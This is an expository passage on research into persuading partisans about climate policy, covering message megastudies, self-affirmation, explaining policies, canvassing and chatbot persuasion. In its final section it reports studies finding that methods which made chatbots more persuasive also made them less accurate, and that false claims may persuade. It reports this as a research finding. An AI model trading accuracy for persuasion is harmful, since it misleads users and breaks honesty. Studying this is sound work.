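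The largest comparison of climate messages found small effects that were similar for both parties. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, 2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six significantly changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. According to a summary of the study, the message about purity increased concern the most, by about 2.5 points. The message about the scientific consensus increased belief in climate change the most, by 3.1 points, or about a seventh of the gap between the parties.

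These results suggest that the purity message can persuade people for a different reason than its designers expected. If it persuades because it fits conservative values, it should persuade conservatives more than liberals. Similar effects in both parties look more like the parallel updating that Coppock describes. In *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, Reinhart and Pobis (2026) quote Voelkel comparing such messages to a physical therapy session, which can show what needs to change but does not fix the problem for good.

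### Making the reader less defensive or less certain

Self-affirmation is meant to weaken the directional goal without changing the argument. People write about a value or quality that matters to them but is unrelated to the political issue. If they reject unwelcome arguments partly to protect their self-image, feeling secure about another part of their life should make them more willing to listen. This could help them weigh the evidence, because the exercise favours neither side and adds no support for the conclusion.

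In the 2000s and 2010s, several teams reported promising results from affirmation exercises with partisans, including Geoffrey Cohen, who ran the party-cue experiments on welfare policies, and his colleagues. Later, separate research teams tried different affirmation exercises and measured political attitudes, factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs and hostility to the other party. They published their results together, and consistently found little effect.

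The task in *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* is closer to Taber and Lodge's, because participants rated the persuasiveness of strong and weak arguments. People who had done the affirmation exercise reported feeling more empathetic and humble, but the exercise did not detectably change their ratings or help them tell strong arguments from weak ones. They rated strong arguments 3.78 on average and weak ones 3.51. Participants' own positions on the issue did not clearly affect the ratings either, so there may have been little bias for the exercise to remove.

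Asking people to explain how a policy would work is meant to make them less sure of themselves, because most people understand complex policies less well than they think and discover the gaps when they try to explain them. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who explained policies in detail became less confident that they understood them and took more moderate positions. People who instead listed reasons for their position did not show these effects. A reader explaining the carbon tax would have to say who pays, how prices change and what people do in response, rather than why they dislike taxes.

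Later studies have not replicated this result. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but none of the key effects on political moderation was statistically significant. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* also lists a failed replication by Walker and colleagues (2023).

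People can evidently notice that they don't understand a policy and still feel strongly about it. Someone who can't explain a carbon tax may oppose it because their party does, or because they think governments should not tax energy. Doubt may also fail to moderate people because it leaves their wishes more room to influence their conclusions, as in Little's model. And Crawford and Ruscio's participants received no new evidence, which their doubts could have made them take more seriously.

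### Conversations with people and with AI systems

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied canvassers who visit voters at home, ask about their experiences, try to listen without judging and tell stories in return. They reported in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016) that these conversations made voters more favourable to transgender people, and that the change lasted for months. In later experiments, some about immigration, conversations that combined arguments with an exchange of stories had small lasting effects, while those that relied on arguments alone had no detectable lasting effect.

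The method may work because voters who don't feel judged have less need to defend themselves. They may also learn something from the stories, although one person's experience is weak evidence about a whole policy. It is unclear how well the method would work for a carbon tax. Broockman and Kalla mainly studied attitudes to groups of people, and a story about someone who has faced prejudice has no obvious equivalent in an argument about fuel prices. A canvasser could listen to a voter's worries about heating bills and win their trust without giving them any reason to think the tax would work.

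Conversations with AI systems offer a way to test whether detailed counter-evidence, fitted to a person's own reasons, can persuade. Two large sets of experiments appeared in 2025. Lin and colleagues had chatbots discuss election candidates with voters and found that the conversations could change how people intended to vote. Hackenburg and colleagues compared ways of making chatbots more persuasive and found that supplying a lot of information mattered more than tailoring messages to personal details. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the chatbots less accurate. A chatbot could directly answer the reader's worry about factories moving abroad, and a true answer would help them weigh the evidence. But few readers can check a long series of specific claims during a conversation, so false ones may persuade them too.

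People are also harder for a chatbot to persuade if they think it is biased against their party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who first read the stronger of two warnings that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. These people also wrote more and argued more, which is consistent with disconfirmation bias. A warning that AI systems can be biased in general made no detectable difference. The stronger party-bias warning reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception fitted the person's party, which is hard to explain if people were only correcting for a political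 slant. For example, a Republican who supports rent control and thinks ChatGPT leans left should find it more convincing when it argues against rent control.
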